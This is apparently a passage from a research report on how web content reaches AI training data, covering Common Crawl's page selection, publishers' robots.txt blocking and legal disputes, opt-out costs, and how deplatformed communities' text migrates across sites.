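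The study estimates the size of the core but doesn't identify the domains in it, their languages, their subjects or the opinions they express. It counts each domain once, however many pages the crawler took from it. Paris and colleagues describe the core as well-linked sites, but they leave the comparison with centrality ranks to later work. The urn contains only domains that Common Crawl's rules allow it to fetch, so 0.4 is not a share of the whole web.

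### Where Google's ranking comes in

Google ranks pages for a particular search, while Common Crawl gives each domain one rank for all purposes. A page can rank well on Google and be missing from Common Crawl. Search marketers regularly ask why, according to *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026), a guide written for them by Common Crawl's head of web intelligence. One reason is that a site may block AI crawlers without its owner realizing.

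For a few years, a search engine's rankings did affect the archive directly. Between 2013 and 2015, a small search company called blekko gave Common Crawl its rankings and other data for 140 million websites and 22 billion pages. Common Crawl hoped the data would help it avoid spam, pornography and pages that relied too heavily on search marketing. IBM bought blekko in 2015, and such donations dwindled. In May 2017, Common Crawl released its first in-house map of links, which it made partly to find new sites to crawl (Common Crawl, 2017).

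Google can still influence the crawl indirectly. A high position in its search results brings a site readers, some of whom have their own websites and may link to it. More links raise the site's centrality rank, which raises the limit on how many of its pages Common Crawl fetches. Readers can also bring income, which helps keep the site online and pays for more pages, including pages written mainly to carry ads.

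The last part of this chain, from links to crawling, has the strongest support. Boldi and Vigna prove that a new link always raises the harmonic centrality of the site it points to, and Common Crawl sets its limits by rank. There is also little doubt that people click on what Google puts first, or that many sites earn money from those visits. The step from readers to links has the weakest support. Sites with high search positions tend to have many links, but this is weak evidence that readers create links, because search engines use links to decide the positions.

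A good test of whether Google's ranking affects a site's centrality would use a change to Google's rules that moved some sites up and others down for reasons unrelated to their links. Common Crawl's rankings are public, so a researcher could check whether the sites that rose later gained centrality. The effect might even favor obscure sites over popular ones, since someone with an unusual question may use Google to find a page that no popular site links to, and then link to it.

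People who want to rank higher on Google also arrange links to their own sites, without relying on readers to create them, and Common Crawl's map includes those links along with all the others.

### Marketers who want a higher rank

Some search marketers now want to raise their centrality in the hope that AI systems will mention their clients. Yesilyurt, a search consultant, built a free tool that shows the rank of about 18 million domains, and also searched for expired domains and found a few with good ranks. Anyone who buys such a domain gets the existing links to it, and so can have a high rank without publishing anything.

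*How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) describes marketers comparing their ranks with competitors' and choosing where to seek links. Burns says one link from a site near the center of the web could do more than dozens from isolated sites. Common Crawl's *From SEO to AIO* (2025) advises businesses to publish in English as well as their own language and to distribute their content across more than one domain. If many businesses follow this advice, the crawl will contain more English and more copies of commercial text, even if Common Crawl doesn't change how it chooses pages.

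It isn't clear that a higher rank gets a business into a model's answers. Burns argues that central sites appear in more monthly crawls and therefore make up more of the training data. But a developer who removes duplicates keeps only one copy of a page, however many times the crawler fetched it, so any benefit would have to come from the crawler fetching more of the site's pages.

Burns also reports preliminary figures from another marketer: AI systems have a 46–48% chance of citing a site ranked first on Google, compared with 19–20% for a site ranked tenth. Many AI systems search the web while they answer, so these figures may reflect live search rather than training. Yesilyurt also treats the cause as an open question.

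### Choosing pages by votes or by usefulness

Pages can also be chosen by users' votes. For GPT-2, its 2019 model, OpenAI made a corpus called WebText from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later made an open version, OpenWebText2. According to Baack, it took the text of every page posted on Reddit up to April 2020 that had received at least three upvotes.

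Reddit's votes also affected which Common Crawl pages developers kept. EleutherAI trained a classifier to recognize text similar to OpenWebText2, whose pages were linked in Reddit posts with at least three votes. It ran the classifier on Common Crawl and kept pages above a similarity threshold, which it set to produce a corpus of the size it needed. Unlike a link, three votes at least suggest that someone liked the page. But Baack objects that most Reddit users are white and male, and that the site struggled for years with abusive communities, whose favorite links probably entered the corpus.

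*CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) tested a more direct method, having a crawler prioritize the pages that developers are most likely to keep. The paper simulated this on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. The crawler scored each page with a classifier that developers already use to filter training text, and followed links from the highest-scoring pages first. A second crawler prioritized pages with the most incoming links, and a third chose pages at random. The number of links to a page predicted its score poorly.

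For each crawler, the researchers then trained a small language model on 20 million pages it had collected and gave the model 23 tests. For comparison, they trained another model on pages drawn from the top-scoring tenth of the whole collection. In a second run for some crawlers, the crawler collected 40 million pages and the classifier picked the best half.

| How the crawler chose pages | Pages collected | Test score, as a share of the comparison model's |
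|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | 20 million | 95.3% |
| At random | 20 million | 78.1% |
| At random | 40 million | 87.7% |
| Most incoming links | 20 million | 69.5% |
| Most incoming links | 40 million | 83.3% |

Choosing pages by their links was worse than choosing them at random. Yu and colleagues estimate that the link-based crawler would have to collect 96 million pages to match their own crawler, which collected 20 million. By that estimate, their crawler collected 21% as many pages as the link-based crawler would need, but it visited 48% as many because it has to visit a page before it can score it.

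These results are stronger evidence against link-based crawling in general than against Common Crawl's method. The simulated crawler counted direct links to individual pages, whereas Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality and limits how much it takes from each. The 900 million pages came from a search engine's index, which had presumably already excluded much of the web's spam. Links may be more useful on the open web, where much of a crawler's task is avoiding spam. Yu and colleagues also trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

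The tests covered skills such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, not whose views the pages expressed, so a better score doesn't mean a fairer selection either. If Common Crawl adopted this method, the preferences built into one filter would determine what entered the archive. Anyone who disagreed with the filter couldn't go back to the pages it rejected, because the archive wouldn't contain them.

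### Common Crawl's case against curation

Common Crawl makes a similar argument for leaving its archive largely unfiltered. It says removing pages would make the archive less useful for research nobody has thought of yet. In 2011 the organization even questioned whether it should remove spam, since someone building a spam filter needs examples. Spam is now the only thing staff monitor and block by hand, but the organization's position on other content hasn't changed. Its director told Baack that people who want to change what a model does should do it "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

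The argument holds up well for pages the crawler has already fetched, because each user can filter them differently. It is a much weaker defense of how the crawler chooses pages, because centrality and the limits on each domain also determine what researchers can study, even though no one at Common Crawl is judging the content. Baack points out that selecting pages this way makes text from communities with little presence online less likely to be included, and suggests asking those communities to help identify sites worth crawling. Because the ranks are public, developers can correct some of the imbalance by giving more weight to low-ranked domains, but only among the pages the crawler fetched.

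## Who blocks AI crawlers: evidence from robots.txt files and paywalls

A high rank raises the number of pages that Common Crawl will take from a site, but the site's owner can still refuse its crawler, CCBot, with two lines in the robots.txt file. The first line names the crawler, and the second, "Disallow: /", closes the whole site to it. An asterisk in place of the name closes the site to every crawler that the file doesn't mention separately. The rule covers only future visits, so a newspaper that blocked CCBot in 2024 is still in the earlier crawls that collected its pages.

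### How blocking spread

Few websites blocked AI crawlers before August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) tracked what happened next using old robots.txt files from the Internet Archive. A month after the announcement, 23% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler. The share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. The share blocking Common Crawl's CCBot rose from 5% to 48% over the whole period, although Common Crawl isn't an AI company.

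Blocking is less common on the web as a whole. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected the robots.txt files of the million websites that Chrome users visit most. In September 2025, 10.6% of these sites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.5% fully blocked CCBot, compared with 4.0% for Google's search crawler. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. The rate varied by subject, from 4.0% for shopping sites to 9.0% for education and more than 14% for news and politics.

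*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024), an earlier audit of 14,000 websites, also examined terms of service. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, it found that robots.txt files restricted only 5% of the text in C4, but that robots.txt files and terms of service together restricted 45%. Crawlers don't normally read terms of service, so the 45% is more relevant to what developers may lawfully use than to what a crawl contains.

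Robots.txt works only if crawlers obey it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did. They also point out that text from a site that blocks a company's training crawler could still reach the model through users' conversations, if the company trains on them. OpenAI, for example, uses a separate crawler to fetch pages that a ChatGPT user asks about, and fewer sites block that crawler than the one that gathers training text.

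A site's owner may not have written the rule that blocks AI crawlers. *Who sets the consent signal?*, a study from November 2026, sorts opt-outs by their origin. It identifies three companies, the shop platforms Shoptet and IdoSell and the German hosting provider PixelX, that add an opt-out to their customers' robots.txt files by default, though customers can change it. Cloudflare and Squarespace offer an opt-out that customers can switch on. Other sites share an identical file, which suggests a plugin or a copied list. One company's default can therefore opt many small sites out of AI crawling, including sites whose owners have no opinion on the subject.

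### Which news outlets block

Both studies of news sites rely on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers grade outlets by hand for political leaning and factual accuracy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched those ratings to the robots.txt files of 3,668 outlets, of which 34.2% blocked GPTBot.

| Rating by Media Bias/Fact Check | Share of outlets blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 58.0% |
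| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. They found that 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites fully blocked at least one of 63 AI crawlers. The 9.1% is more than twice the 3.7% in the table, mainly because it includes sites that blocked any of these crawlers. For GPTBot alone, the rates were 52.5% and 4.7%, close to the other study's.

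The headline blocking rates also exclude sites with no robots.txt file. About a quarter of working misinformation sites have none, compared with 4% of reputable ones, and a crawler may treat a missing file as permission. Including those sites lowers the rates to 57.8% for reputable sites and 6.7% for misinformation sites.

The two studies' agreement suggests that they counted correctly, but it doesn't show that the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings they both use are right. If its reviewers misjudge a type of outlet, both studies contain the same mistake. The ratings also mostly cover English-language sources.

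The rates don't show that an outlet's politics causes it to block or admit crawlers. The table treats leaning and accuracy separately, and neutral outlets may simply be more accurate, larger or better staffed. Larger sites do seem more likely to block crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 14 working misinformation sites among the 10,000 most popular websites, and four of them (29%) blocked at least one AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general but half the rate for reputable news. Fourteen sites are too few to settle how much of the gap popularity explains. Neither study sorted outlets by their source of income, so the prediction that subscription-funded publishers will be the first to close their sites to crawlers remains untested.

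Websites with politically balanced audiences block AI crawlers more often than those with one-sided audiences, and this gap appeared after AI companies became an issue for publishers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the robots.txt files of about 15,200 websites that *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson and colleagues, 2018) had scored by the politics of the people who shared them on Twitter. In September 2022, before OpenAI had released ChatGPT or announced GPTBot, 2.6% of sites with a balanced audience blocked CCBot, as did 3.0% of those with a one-sided audience. By 2025, 18.5% of the balanced sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly left-leaning sites and 7.0% of strongly right-leaning ones, and the results for CCBot were similar. The gap therefore isn't a long-standing difference in how carefully the two kinds of site maintain their files.

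In this wider group, left-leaning and right-leaning sites block AI crawlers at almost the same rate, although the gap is large among news outlets. The remaining difference is between sites with a mixed audience and sites with a partisan one.

### Refusals that robots.txt doesn't show

A website's server can also refuse a crawler directly by returning an error. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by requesting each site's homepage under a neutral name, then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI. If a site answered the first request but refused a later one, the crawler's name was probably the reason.

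| Name on the request | Reputable sites that refused | Misinformation sites that refused |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |

There was no gap for ClaudeBot. Among sites that refused both crawler names, 47% of the reputable sites also blocked both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites. A study of robots.txt files alone therefore misses most of the blocking by misinformation sites and makes them look more open to crawlers than they are.

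This is the best reason to doubt that the rates in robots.txt files directly reflect what a crawler collects. It is unclear how much this matters for Common Crawl, because the researchers didn't send requests under CCBot's name, and a server could block ClaudeBot but allow CCBot.

### What the outlet rates would do to a corpus

Suppose neutral and right-leaning outlets each publish 1,000 articles of the same length. If 58.0% of the neutral articles and 4.1% of the right-leaning ones are off limits, a crawler collects 420 neutral articles and 959 right-leaning ones. If the two groups wrote equally about a topic, the collected articles on it would be about 30% neutral and 70% right-leaning.

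This calculation makes several assumptions:

- Within each group, outlets that block crawlers publish as much on average as those that don't.
- The crawler obeys robots.txt, sites treat it as they treat GPTBot, and no server refuses it in other ways.
- The crawler reaches the same share of each group's open pages, and later filters keep the same share too.
- Blocked articles don't enter the corpus by any other route.

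The first assumption may understate the effect. If the neutral outlets that block are mostly large newspapers with hundreds of reporters, they publish more than 58% of neutral articles, and the neutral share of the crawl falls below 30%. The last assumption overstates the effect, probably by a lot, because old captures, copies and licences supply articles that a crawler can't fetch today.

### What has changed in FineWeb

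Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for a shift in FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl published by the AI company Hugging Face. Between its first release of 2020 crawl data and a release from 2025, the share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, as expected from the blocking rates. But news from these outlets was already a tiny part of FineWeb, so even a large relative fall affects only a small share of the dataset.

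They also report an increase in "hyperpartisan" text, meaning text from sites strongly associated with one side, but give three sets of figures for it.

| How they classified sites | Period | Change in share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings | 2020 to 2025 | Right from 19.3% to 24.8%; left from 18.9% to 22.4% |
| By the politics of Twitter users who shared them | 2020 to 2025 | Both sides together from 27.7% to 31.0% |
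| Apparently by the same Twitter measure | Before 2023 to after 2023 | Left up by 54.6%, right up by 43.5%, balanced down by 11.3% |

The two sides add up to 47.2% of tokens in 2025 in the first row but 31.0% in the second, and the paper doesn't reconcile these figures. The denominators are also unclear. Partisan outlets can hardly supply nearly half of everything in FineWeb, so the first row's percentages are presumably shares of the text from rated outlets.

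The third row doesn't fit the second either. If left, right and balanced sites account for all the text, the changes in the third row are possible only if partisan sites supplied between 17% and 21% of it before 2023, but the second row puts their share at 27.7% in 2020. All three sets of figures point to an increase, but it could be anywhere from an eighth to a half.

The word "hyperpartisan" may also mislead, because the Twitter measure is based on who shares a site, not on what the site publishes. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for pairs of words that were unusually common on these sites, the results for left-leaning sites included "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the US medical research agency. The results for right-leaning sites included "Jesus" with "God". Some of this text seems to come from universities and churches.

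The second row at least allows a rough check on whether blocking could produce a change of this size. Suppose the text starts out 27.7% partisan and the rest balanced, and blocking removes about 7% of the partisan text and 18.5% of the balanced text, as the 2025 blocking rates suggest. The partisan share then rises to 30.4%, close to the 31.0% in the paper. This match doesn't establish the cause, because the calculation treats every site as equally large and ignores everything else that changed on the web between 2020 and 2025, such as how much partisan sites published. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti make no causal claim.

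They found no sign that blocking has made the text less educational. They graded 10,000 passages from each FineWeb release since 2015 with the classifier that Hugging Face uses to select FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb's subset of highly educational text. The share that qualified rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. This result is compatible with the political shift, because the classifier measures usefulness for teaching and can't detect a change in who is reporting the news. But it does count against the broader worry that publishers' withdrawal is leaving only junk.

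### What it costs to honor opt-outs retroactively

Common Crawl follows the robots.txt file in force on the day of its visit. The Swiss researchers who built the open language model Apertus applied a stricter rule (*Apertus*, 2025). In January 2025, they fetched the robots.txt files of the million English and the million non-English domains that contribute the most text to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. If a site's file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted all text from that site, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their multilingual ones.

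The Apertus team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the model's successor, reports that excluding sites known to have opted out would remove about 2% of one large collection of web pages with images, while keeping only sites in the team's database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%. Estimates of how much data developers lose by respecting consent therefore depend heavily on how they treat sites that have expressed no preference.

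Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, filtered FineWeb-Edu to remove sites that had opted out of AI crawling, which cut 8% of its tokens. The sites that lost the most documents mainly covered news, science and health. News articles and science and technology made up a smaller share of the remaining text than before, and personal blogs made up a larger share. The mix of subjects and formats otherwise changed very little.

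To test how leaving out opted-out sites affects performance, Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100 billion tokens each. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the one trained without opted-out sites averaged 42.8. When the researchers removed another 1,158 news publishers, or 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6.

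Medicine was an exception. When the researchers returned the blocked medical sites to the training text near the end of a longer run, the score on a test of biomedical questions rose from 61.4 to 63.0. Blocked text also seemed to help models resist deliberately misleading statements, an effect the researchers attribute partly to newspapers.

These tests suggest that a developer who watches only general test scores would hardly notice that news publishers' text was missing, and would have little reason to replace it. None of the tests measures political leaning or whose views a model repeats.

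### How paywalled articles get into a crawl

Many paywalls don't stop a crawler. On some news sites, the server sends the whole article to anyone who requests the page, along with a program that hides the text if the reader has no subscription. The reader's browser runs this program. CCBot saves the page without running it, so it gets the complete article. If the server holds the text back until a subscriber logs in, the crawler gets only the opening lines.

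According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, Alex Reisner, investigating for The Atlantic in November 2025, found millions of articles in Common Crawl's archive from publications that charge their readers, including The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and The New Yorker. Whether a paywall keeps an article out of a crawl depends on how the publisher's engineers built it, although economic models of free and paid text assume that it does. A newspaper with a weak paywall and no robots.txt rule could be fully represented in a corpus, while a free one that blocks CCBot is missing.

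### The dispute between publishers and Common Crawl

Reisner's more serious accusation was that Common Crawl had misled publishers who asked it to delete their articles. The New York Times made such a request in July 2023, and a spokesperson said in November that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers, asked in July 2024. Five months later, Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that about half of its members' content was gone from the archive. Other publishers heard that removal was 50%, 70% and then 80% complete.

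Reisner found large amounts of this material still in the archive. File-system records showed no change to any content file since 2016. But the archive's public search tool reported "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles. It gave similarly wrong answers for more than 1,000 other domains.

Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, replied the day the article appeared. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) denies lying to publishers. He writes that Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and does not log in to websites or use any method designed to evade restrictions. Because of their standard format, its archive files would break if anyone edited them after publication. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl therefore leaves the publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its search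 tools. Skrenta adds that those tools exist to help people search, not to provide legal confirmation of what the archive holds.

Neither account disputes that the old files still contain the articles. Their disagreement about paywalls is mainly over wording, since a crawler that saves what a server sends to everyone hasn't broken into anything, even if the publisher meant only subscribers to read it. Skrenta's reply is weakest on the progress reports. If nobody can edit the files, it is unclear what was 50% or 80% complete, and PPC Land notes that he did not tell Reisner where the figures came from.

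The faulty search results matter to researchers as well as publishers. Anyone who used the search tool to check which newspapers were in the archive would have concluded that the Times was missing from ten years of crawls.

Publishers increased the pressure in 2026. In late April, the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, as Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the Alliance demands that Common Crawl delete articles on request, forbid the use of its archive for AI, and warn users that it can't authorize them to use publishers' work.

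A second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter in June. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that the group's lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's statements to publishers amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. In the letter, Digital Content Next also rejects the idea that publishers should have to opt out, because copyright law normally requires permission first. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter, but told a Common Crawl forum that the organization was helping develop open standards that let website owners state how others may use their content.

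By then, Common Crawl's public register of opt-outs included the BBC, The Guardian, the Financial Times and Reuters, and the News/Media Alliance's entry alone covered more than 900 news sites. If Common Crawl met all the publishers' demands, professional journalism would largely disappear from the free archive. Companies that could afford licences would still have access to it, but most of the university groups and small developers for whom Common Crawl's founder set up the archive would not.

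Deletion would also come late, because developers have already built C4, FineWeb and more than 50 other datasets from the archive, and users have downloaded these datasets tens of millions of times.

The legal fight has since spread to other suppliers of web text. In November 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) listed a new lawsuit by US newspapers against Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine, and another by Canadian publishers against Anthropic. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that The New York Times and a group of regional papers accuse Brave of collecting their articles and selling them to leading AI companies as training data. If the accusation is true, those companies could still get articles through a search engine's index even when the publisher blocks every AI crawler.

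### Old captures, copies and licences

A corpus usually combines crawls from many years, and the older ones predate most blocking. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains have since closed to CCBot. A developer who downloads the dataset today still gets that text.

Articles archived before publishers blocked crawlers reduce the shift in the earlier example. Suppose each group published 1,000 articles before the blocking began, and the archive has all of them. The corpus then contains 1,420 neutral articles and 1,959 right-leaning ones, a split of 42% to 58% instead of 30% to 70%. If the developer also applies today's opt-outs to the older articles, as the Apertus team did, the split returns to 30% to 70%. Applying opt-outs to older articles can therefore make a corpus less representative of what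 publishers published, unless the developer reweights the remaining articles.

Some blocked journalism also reaches training data through copies on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times article. Removing opted-out sites reduced these from 0.354% of documents to 0.267%, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained. Much of it came from sites that had republished Times articles. This may be why removing news publishers barely affected the models' knowledge of current affairs. A copied article contains its author's judgments as well as its facts, but the sites that copy articles may not choose a representative set.

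Licences restore a publisher's text to one developer at a time. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times of London, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde all admitted OpenAI's crawlers while explicitly blocking others. The researchers link such exceptions to licensing deals. A survey that checks only whether sites block GPTBot classes these newspapers as open, although they block most of OpenAI's competitors.

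In the example with old captures, a licence for half of the 580 blocked neutral articles would raise the neutral share from 42% to 47%, but only for the company that paid. Two developers who start from the same Common Crawl archive can therefore end up with different proportions of news, depending on their contracts. To work out the difference, outsiders would have to know what each licence covers and whether it permits training or only quotation in answers.

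Old captures also miss recent events. A corpus could contain all of a newspaper's coverage of the 2016 US election and almost none of its coverage of the 2024 election. For 2024, a developer without a licence would have to rely on copies of the newspaper's articles and on coverage from outlets that stayed open to crawlers.

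## What happens to text when platforms ban users, communities or sites

Deplatforming is the removal of a user, a community or a whole site by a platform or infrastructure company. It can make text unavailable to everyone, whereas a newspaper that blocks CCBot keeps its articles online for human readers. The people who wrote the removed text can often post elsewhere, and the effect on a training corpus depends largely on where they go.

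Imagine a forum with 10,000 pages, 1,000 of them by one community. A crawler collects a fifth of the forum, so the community supplies 200 of the 2,000 pages it takes, or 10%. The forum then bans the community and deletes its pages. The next crawl could turn out in several ways:

| What happens to the community's text | Its pages | All pages | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reposts it | 0 | 1,800 | 0% |
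| All of it moves behind a login | 0 | 1,800 | 0% |
| Half of it moves to a small open site, and the crawler takes everything there | 500 | 2,300 | 22% |
| It disappears, but the developer adds the crawl from before the ban (with no pages in common) | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |

In the third row, the community publishes half as much as before, but its share of the corpus more than doubles because the crawler reaches all of a small site and only a fifth of a large one. Common Crawl's limit of 1,000 pages for a new domain would allow a full crawl of the small site. If the new site had 20,000 pages, the crawler would reach only 5% of them. Having its own site also makes the community easier to filter out, since one entry in a list of banned domains removes the whole site.

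Researchers have studied bans as natural experiments, which are events that nobody arranged for research but that changed one group's situation on a known date. The researchers mostly counted users, visits and posts.

### Parler's six weeks offline

On 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right. Parler returned on another host on 25 February. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) studied what its users did while it was offline.

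The data came from people the Nielsen Company pays to let it track their devices. The researchers chose 344 who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020, and 652 similar people who had spent that long on other fringe sites but not on Parler. They compared how the two groups' habits changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If the chance of visiting another fringe site on a given day rose by 15 percentage points among Parler users and by 4 points in the other group, the estimated effect of the shutdown would be 11 points. The subtraction removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the news from Washington.

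Parler's shutdown raised the share of its users who visited other fringe sites on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on desktop computers and 15.9 on phones. The share who visited Parler itself fell by 7.4 points on desktop computers and 17.6 on phones. Across all fringe sites, including Parler, the net change was small and not statistically significant.

This study has the strongest design of the migration studies, but it measures visits, so it counts a person who reads Gab for a day the same as one who posts there fifty times. Some of the alternatives also produce little text for a crawler. Rumble and BitChute are video sites, and Telegram, a messaging app, is less public. Parler users could have kept up their habits completely while most of their writing disappeared from the crawlable web. The period was also unusual, and banning a whole network may not have the same effect as banning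 one person. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) used Google searches and Wikipedia page views to study more than a hundred bans and found that attention fell.

### Two communities that moved from Reddit to Voat

Voat was a near copy of Reddit with very little moderation, and anyone could read it without an account. It took in two large communities after Reddit banned them: FatPeopleHate, which mocked overweight people, in June 2015, and GreatAwakening, which promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, in September 2018. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, estimated what became of everyone who had posted in either community in the six months before its ban. Their counts imply these shares:

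| After the ban | FatPeopleHate (70,739 users) | GreatAwakening (24,569 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit only | 65% | 29% |
| Used both Reddit and Voat | 15% | 29% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit and didn't join Voat | 16% | 22% |

About 20% of FatPeopleHate's users left Reddit after the community was banned, compared with 42% of GreatAwakening's. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites an estimate that about 15% of affected users left after the "Great Ban" of 2020, when Reddit removed many communities at once.

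The Voat figures are much less certain. Only 1,315 GreatAwakening users, or 5%, appeared on Voat under the same name. Monti and colleagues reached 49% by counting the newcomers to the matching Voat community over six months, subtracting the number expected without a ban, and assuming that the rest came from Reddit. Some people surely changed their names. But *Waiting for Q* (Papasavva and Mariconti, 2023) reports that "Q", the anonymous author at the center of QAnon, used the message board 4chan to direct followers to a new Voat community nine days after the Reddit ban, so some of the newcomers may never have posted in the Reddit community.

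For a corpus, the number of posts matters more than the number of people. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in the matching Voat communities for 90 days before and after each ban. FatPeopleHate went from 180 to 46,750, and GreatAwakening from 3,727 to 36,051. The counts have no comparison group, but FatPeopleHate grew so much that this matters little. Most of this text was new. The bans didn't move old Reddit threads to Voat, so a crawler that arrived after a ban would have found the community's later writing but not its earlier writing.

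The text also became harsher. Among users whom Monti and colleagues could match by name across the two sites, the average share of toxic comments rose from 25% on Reddit to 35% on Voat for FatPeopleHate, and from 28% to 36% for GreatAwakening. The classifier that labeled the comments is right about 84% of the time. Its errors would affect the figures for both sites, so the increase is more reliable than the percentages themselves. According to earlier research that Ahmed summarizes, the FatPeopleHate users who stayed on Reddit used much less hate speech than before. The ban may therefore have made Reddit's text less hateful and Voat's more so.

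The bans also affected people who had nothing to do with them. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) examined six Voat communities devoted to subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures. Toxicity in these communities doubled as people arrived after successive Reddit bans. Newcomers made up 60–80% of active users in most periods, although fewer than 5% of them became central members in most months. The researchers couldn't tell which newcomers came from banned communities and which found Voat independently, so the doubling can't be attributed to the bans alone.

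The Reddit counterparts of the six Voat communities produced 158 times as many posts and comments. In a corpus that included everything from both, about 0.6% of the posts and comments would come from Voat. If a crawler could read only Voat, all the corpus's text from the two sites would come from Voat.

### Voat's closure

Voat ran out of money and closed on 25 December 2020, after giving its users four days' notice. Papasavva and Mariconti tracked its QAnon communities to Poal, another Reddit-like site.

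The researchers found 862 usernames on both Voat and Poal. That is 43% of Poal's QAnon users but only about 6% of Voat's, because Poal's community was much smaller. The true share of Voat's QAnon users who moved is probably higher, since matching by name misses anyone who picked a new one. Still, the data don't support the claim in the paper's summary that about half of them moved to Poal.

The amount of text also shrank with each move. In Papasavva and Mariconti's data, Reddit's GreatAwakening averaged about 4,200 comments a day over seven months, while Monti and colleagues put its average at 10,000. The two main QAnon communities on Voat together averaged more than 3,300 a day after the ban. The three communities tracked on Poal had 133,557 comments by September 2021, which works out to at most about 520 a day since Voat closed. Daily output therefore fell by between a fifth and two-thirds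 with the move to Voat, then by at least five-sixths of what remained with the move to Poal.

What remained was easy to crawl. Poal showed its posts to visitors without an account, and in 2021 its robots.txt file admitted crawlers.

Most of Voat's text is still available, although the site has closed. Mekacher and Papasavva (2022), in *I Can't Keep It Up*, rebuilt it from pages saved by the Internet Archive and published 2.4 million submissions and 16.3 million comments, which anyone can download. Their work also gives a rare measure of how much an archive misses. An earlier project had collected 176,000 submissions and 1.45 million comments directly from 241 Voat communities while the site was running. About 26% of those submissions and 37% of those comments were missing from the archived pages. The share was probably higher for comments because people kept adding them after the archive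 last copied a page. Common Crawl copies pages separately, so its gaps will be different.

### Banned Twitter users on Gettr

Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, examined whether it matters that people who move to a fringe platform by choice can go back. They compared two groups of verified users on Gettr, a copy of Twitter that attracted many people on the American right. Twitter had banned the 454 users in one group, while the 1,588 in the other still had working Twitter accounts. The data cover July 2021 to May 2022 and include 15 million Gettr posts and 12 million tweets.

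On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others, though 69% of the others were active on Twitter. The podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr in January 2022, bringing many followers, and quit ten days later. Many users then left, but banned users who had joined in July 2021 did not leave faster than before.

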